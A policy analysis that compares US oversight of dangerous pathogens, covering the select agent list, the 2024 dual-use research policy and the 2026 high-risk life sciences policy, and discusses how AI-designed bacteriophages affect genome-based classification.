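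The committee thought prediction was not feasible and might not be for decades, possibly for more than a century. Whether a microbe causes disease depends on how its genes interact with one another, the host's immune system and the environment. Laboratory tests cannot always show whether a microbe is dangerous either, since some human pathogens have no suitable animal host in which to measure virulence. A law that imposes penalties also needs more certainty than a scientific estimate of risk provides.

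Its other reason was that officials decide what to list partly on factors that can't be read from a genome, such as the economic damage an outbreak would cause, intelligence about who wants the agent, and whether a vaccine exists. Even if officials could predict an organism's biology perfectly, they could not decide from that alone whether to list it. The same virus could pose a severe threat in one decade and a modest one in the next, after a good vaccine arrived.

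The committee did think existing technology could handle classification. For each listed agent, experts would decide which parts a genome needed to count as complete and how closely each part had to match known examples. A company or an inspector could then apply the same test and get the same answer. The committee called this a "brighter line". It would show whether the law treated an organism as a listed agent, but not whether the organism worked or how dangerous it was.

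The committee also described a "yellow flag" database of sequences that might contribute to a threat without being select agents themselves. It would be advisory, so its managers could update it faster than a regulation. This would help with the complaint that lists become outdated, but the database would have no legal force.

The committee offered these ideas for consideration but did not recommend adopting either. It had not studied their costs, and it recognized that publishing the essential parts of a pathogen could help people who wanted to cause harm, though it thought the added risk was small because the information was already public. It did recommend that the government define what each name covers clearly enough for someone to determine an agent's status from its genome, and that the definition include modified and chimeric forms that experts believed would probably act like select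 agents. As of August 2026, the HHS list still set no threshold of genetic similarity for any virus. The conotoxin entry remained an exception because it gave a detailed sequence definition.

### What AI-designed viruses change

In 2010 the committee wrote that designing a genome from scratch was "science fiction" and that no one had designed even a single genetic pathway. AI has since made that judgment out of date. In August 2026 *Science* published work by Stanford researchers who had used Evo, an AI model of genomes, to design complete viruses that infect bacteria. *Scientists unveil first AI-designed virus* (Weber, 2026) reported that they created 16 new viruses.

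These viruses attack bacteria, not people, and might help to treat infections that resist antibiotics. The researchers modeled hundreds of candidate genomes on a well-studied natural virus and found 16 that worked in laboratory tests, according to 张 (2026), in *AI首次从零生成功能性病毒，此类技术带来的生物安全问题不容忽视*, an article in a Chinese science newspaper. Some of the new viruses overcame the defenses of two bacterial strains that resisted the natural virus.

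The result weakens one step in the committee's reasoning. The committee had argued that people who could not predict what a genome would do could not design a new one. It accepted that researchers could find useful single molecules by trial and selection without understanding them, but thought this extremely unlikely to work for a whole genome. The Stanford team used a model to generate enough plausible designs and then tested them, so it did not need to know in advance which would succeed.

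A rule that determines whether a scientist has committed a crime has to classify a particular genome correctly, preferably before anyone has grown the organism. A method that succeeds a few times in hundreds of attempts can be very useful to a designer but useless as a legal test. AI has therefore weakened the committee's reassurance about new agents more than it has weakened the committee's finding that the law could not rely on prediction. AI is improving so quickly that the committee's timescale of decades or a century is no longer a safe basis for policy. But designing a virus that kills bacteria in a dish is little evidence that a model could predict how a new virus would affect people or spread among them.

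The committee pointed out that a tool that accurately recognized dangerous genomes could also help someone design them. The Stanford team suggested leaving sensitive viral sequences out of the data used to train such models. That may make the models less useful to an attacker, but it would presumably also make them worse at recognizing the threats regulators care about.

AI tools can also design new proteins, and the United States is moving from voluntary screening of synthetic DNA orders toward binding rules (Hopkins 2026, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*). The more immediate problem for the select agent list is the boundary that in 2010 the committee wanted the government to define. The regulations cover a listed virus that has been "genetically modified", but they do not say how different a design based on that virus must be to count as something new.

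## What happened when research policy moved beyond the list

While the select agent list stayed much the same, the White House twice rewrote the conditions for federal funding of pathogen research. The 2024 policy combined a longer list of agents with a category that had no list. The 2026 policy dropped the list of agents altogether. Both policies are separate from the select agent regulations, which remain in force, but they offer the best available evidence on whether the government can oversee dangerous research without naming the agents.

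### The two categories of the 2024 policy

The White House science office issued the final *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* on May 6, 2024, although some accounts call it a draft. It was to take effect a year later, to give funding agencies and laboratories time to prepare.

Category 1 covered dual-use research of concern (DURC), legitimate work whose results someone could readily misuse to cause serious harm. An experiment fell into this category if it involved an agent on the policy's list, if experts could reasonably expect it to produce one of nine outcomes (such as easier spread, drug resistance or a change in the hosts a pathogen infects), and if the institution or funder judged that the results were open to serious misuse.

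The list included every select agent, every pathogen in the highest National Institutes of Health (NIH) risk group, and most of those in the group below. CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, counted 91 agents, up from 15 under the previous rules. The policy used the select agent list but gave the select agent program no new role. An agent that nobody had classified yet, such as a chimeric virus, could also come under the policy without being listed. The institution had to assess the agent, which fell within Category 1 if it needed one of the two highest levels of laboratory containment.

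Category 2 covered work that could create a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPP), whatever organism the work started with. A PEPP is a pathogen altered so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or evades existing immunity, and so might start a pandemic. Scientists had to judge whether the result was "likely capable of wide and uncontrollable spread" in people and would probably cause at least moderate disease. A department-level panel reviewed these projects before a senior official decided whether to fund them. The funding agency itself could approve Category 1 work.

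Many biosecurity specialists welcomed the policy. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Dual Use Research of Concern (DURC) and Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential* called it "a major step forward" and urged Congress to extend it to privately funded research. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, gave it an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was clearer and more specific than the old guidance, but he was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects.

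Others thought it still relied too much on lists. The 2026 policy calls its predecessors "list-based", and Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the earlier frameworks as built around a limited list of pathogens. That description fits Category 1 but not Category 2, which covered any pathogen that scientists might turn into a pandemic threat.

### What biosafety practitioners thought of it

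The people who would have had to apply the policy worried more about the parts that relied on judgment. In October 2024, researchers held a two-day workshop in Reno, Nevada, with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff, scientists and others from American research institutions. In *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025) analyzed more than 200,000 words of transcripts from its 16 small-group discussions and two plenary sessions. They grouped the comments by theme and did not count how many people held each view.

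Most participants supported the policy's aims but found the text wordy and its main terms vague. They asked what "reasonably" and "highly transmissible" meant, and expected institutions to interpret the same rule differently. They wanted real examples and instructions on what a risk mitigation plan should contain and what inspectors would look for. Several also wanted a regulation with fines, because the policy applied only to institutions that took federal money.

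One participant called the choice between a list and a flexible definition a "weird stalemate". People need a list for guidance, this participant said, but then treat anything outside it as "automatically okay". The Federation of American Scientists made the same complaint about the select agent program, so the workshop gives some support to both sides. Another participant predicted that researchers would become "wordsmiths" who described their experiments to avoid review, and that the policy would become a "paper regulation", like much of the select agent regime.

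Some of the complaints were based on misreadings of the policy. Category 1 applied only to agents on its list, which did not include ordinary laboratory *E. coli*, but one participant feared having to review every *E. coli* experiment on campus that changed which hosts the bacterium could infect. Category 1 also covered all the animal and plant pathogens on USDA's lists, although another participant called the policy "all human-focused" and Gillum and colleagues repeated the point as fact. Professionals were misreading the policy's scope five months after publication, which suggests that bad drafting can make even a list unclear.

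The organizers invited people through professional networks, so the 45 participants may not represent the field. The participants were also predicting problems with a policy that had not started, and most funding agencies had not yet explained how they would apply it. The study is good evidence that the policy's text confused experienced readers, but it can't show how the policy would have worked after a year in use.

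### Whether the 2024 policy ever operated

On May 5, 2025, one day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. The order paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a pathogen or toxin more dangerous in specified ways, and called for a replacement policy within 120 days.

Accounts of what happened to the 2024 policy differ. Gillum and colleagues wrote that the order rescinded it, while an NIH announcement from before the order said that the policy "goes into effect May 6, 2025". NIH's formal notices show what happened at that agency. NIH (2025) told researchers in January that it would start asking for the required documents on May 6. On May 7 it withdrew those instructions in its *Implementation Update* (2025), which said that the order superseded NIH's implementation and called the policy "proposed".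 The policy was final, though that word may be one source of the idea that it was only a draft. NIH never put the policy into practice, and the White House formally replaced it in July 2026.

For more than a year, the order's own definition applied, with no list of agents or independent review body. NIH told the institutions it funded to search their projects for dangerous gain-of-function work by June 30, 2025, according to a notice the University of Maine passed on to its researchers. NIH and other funders paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reported in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Scientists objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and that some of the paused antibody studies had no direct connection to a pathogen.

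The 2024 policy had excluded the tuberculosis bacterium from Category 1 by name, so everyone could see that decision in advance. Under the order, each institution and NIH had to decide whether a tuberculosis experiment met a general definition, and they had reason to be cautious. Some of the pauses may have been justified, since a strain that resisted the main drugs could be very dangerous. But the large number of paused tuberculosis projects suggests that a definition without a list can cover work that experts had already decided to exclude.

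### How the 2026 policy works

The replacement is dated July 20, 2026, more than ten months after the order's deadline. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes itself as a shift from a list-based to a "risk-based approach". It bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the work could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes are:

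- making an agent's effects more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms (hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules)
- disrupting immunity or the effectiveness of a vaccine
- making an agent resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect
- making it more stable or transmissible, or easier to disseminate
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
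- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or reconstructing an eradicated or extinct agent

The first six outcomes condense the nine in the old Category 1, and the seventh comes from Category 2. But the new policy removed the list that had limited most of these outcomes to particular agents, and it replaced review with a ban.

The policy defines a biological agent as any microorganism or infectious material, natural or engineered, that can harm a person, an animal, a plant or another living organism. That definition covers the *E. coli* experiments that worried the workshop participant. It also seems to cover viruses that attack only bacteria, such as those the Stanford team designed with AI. The ban does not cover purely computational design unless it involves a foreign country or organization of concern, but the policy applies once a proposal includes making the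 agent.

The policy therefore relies mainly on the test of societal consequences to narrow its scope. It describes "significant negative" consequences as an event with a "substantially negative outcome", which adds little, but it also gives examples, such as a surge in admissions that overwhelms hospitals. Those consequences must also be weighed against the benefits of research that contributes to medical countermeasures. Two competent reviewers could weigh these differently and disagree about whether the same experiment is banned.

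The policy allows research that "could potentially" lead to one of the outcomes, and to serious consequences, after review. An outcome is potential if experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood". The policy does not define "substantial risk", the phrase that separates much of the banned work from work that a reviewer may approve.

The scientist leading a project first decides whether the work might qualify and must attest to that decision in writing. If it might, the scientist and an institutional committee of at least five experts analyze its risks and benefits. A single independent federal body then reviews the proposal, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation to the funding agency, which makes the final decision. Each year, the federal body may also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists attested that their work did not qualify.

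Violators can lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. The penalty can apply to someone who fails to recognize that an experiment has unexpectedly become dangerous gain-of-function research, and recognizing that is a lot to ask under a definition this loose. Grant terms must also make compliance "material" to the government's payment decisions. That term comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue people who obtain its money through false statements.

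The definition does not use the select agent list. The policy mentions the select agent regulations only to say that it does not change them and that the review body needs expertise in them. It does use a list of foreign countries, institutions and individuals of concern, and officials must review that list at least once a year.

### The reaction and the November deadline

NIH director Jay Bhattacharya defended the policy on three grounds: some research is too risky to pursue at all, the whole research enterprise has to watch for risk, and scientists, institutions and funders must answer for their assessments (quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026). The first is an argument for a ban, which could still name agents. The second is a better argument for dropping the list, because it makes every laboratory, including those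 that hold no select agents, consider what its work might produce.

The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy "broadly defines several categories of research" and that closing them down would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to Infection Control Today (2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy was meant to "put a chill" on infectious disease research in general. SEJ reported Lipsitch's criticism that the ways officials could implement the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". His criticism is harder to dismiss as resistance to regulation, because he wants strict controls and had found the 2024 policy fairly clear.

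Much depends on guidance that the funding agencies have yet to publish. The policy set no single effective date. It gave agencies 90 days to set up the review body and 120 days, until November 17, 2026, to issue guidance to institutions, but another passage allows 180 days for agency guidance, until mid-January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said paused projects could enter the new review process only once the guidance and the review body were in place.

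The new system was not fully working by mid-November. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a tracker of research rules with entries up to November 16, still listed the policy among future changes and showed no NIH guidance for it. The pause under the 2025 order therefore continued. The tracker also listed a draft NIH biosafety policy that would replace the guidelines containing the agency's risk groups. The draft would use tiered, risk-based review instead, so research policy may move further from lists.

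### How the three sets of rules compare

| | Select agent rules | 2024 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Anyone who holds a listed agent, however funded | Recipients of federal life-science funding | Recipients of federal life-science funding, who must also report privately funded work of concern |
| What triggers the duties | Holding a listed agent, which is usually easy to check | Category 1: a listed agent, an expected outcome and a judgment about misuse; Category 2: a judgment about pandemic potential | An expected outcome and a judgment about its consequences |
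| Unlisted agents | Not covered | Covered by Category 2, and by Category 1 if unclassified and in need of high containment | Covered |
| Sanctions | Civil penalties, loss of registration, prison | Loss of current and future funding | Loss of funding, up to five years' ineligibility, possible liability for false statements |

The comparison supports the regulators' claim that a list is clearer. Practitioners could not agree on what the 2024 policy covered, the order's definition covered a surprising amount of tuberculosis research, and a leading advocate of stricter rules cannot predict how officials will apply the 2026 policy. But some of this confusion came from poor drafting and late guidance, which better rules could avoid. CDC also received requests for clearer definitions in its entry for chimeric coronaviruses, so listing an agent does not guarantee clarity.

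The critics have the better case on coverage, because both policies could apply to a dangerous virus that matched no entry on the select agent list. Privately funded work remains a gap. The 2026 policy only encourages companies without federal funding to adopt similar oversight, though failing to do so may affect their future eligibility for federal money. It also acknowledges that stopping such work everywhere would require further legislation.

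The two policies do not show that a risk-based law would fail. Their reach is limited because they work through funding conditions, not because they define research by outcome. Nobody has yet tried to enforce an outcome-based definition against every American laboratory with criminal penalties. Fair notice would matter far more under such a law than it does for a grant.

There is also no record yet of how the new review body decides cases, and no evidence on whether either policy prevented an accident. The body's audits may eventually provide a direct test of the regulators' preference for named agents. That preference will look much stronger if the body's experts often disagree with scientists who attested in good faith that their work fell outside the definition.
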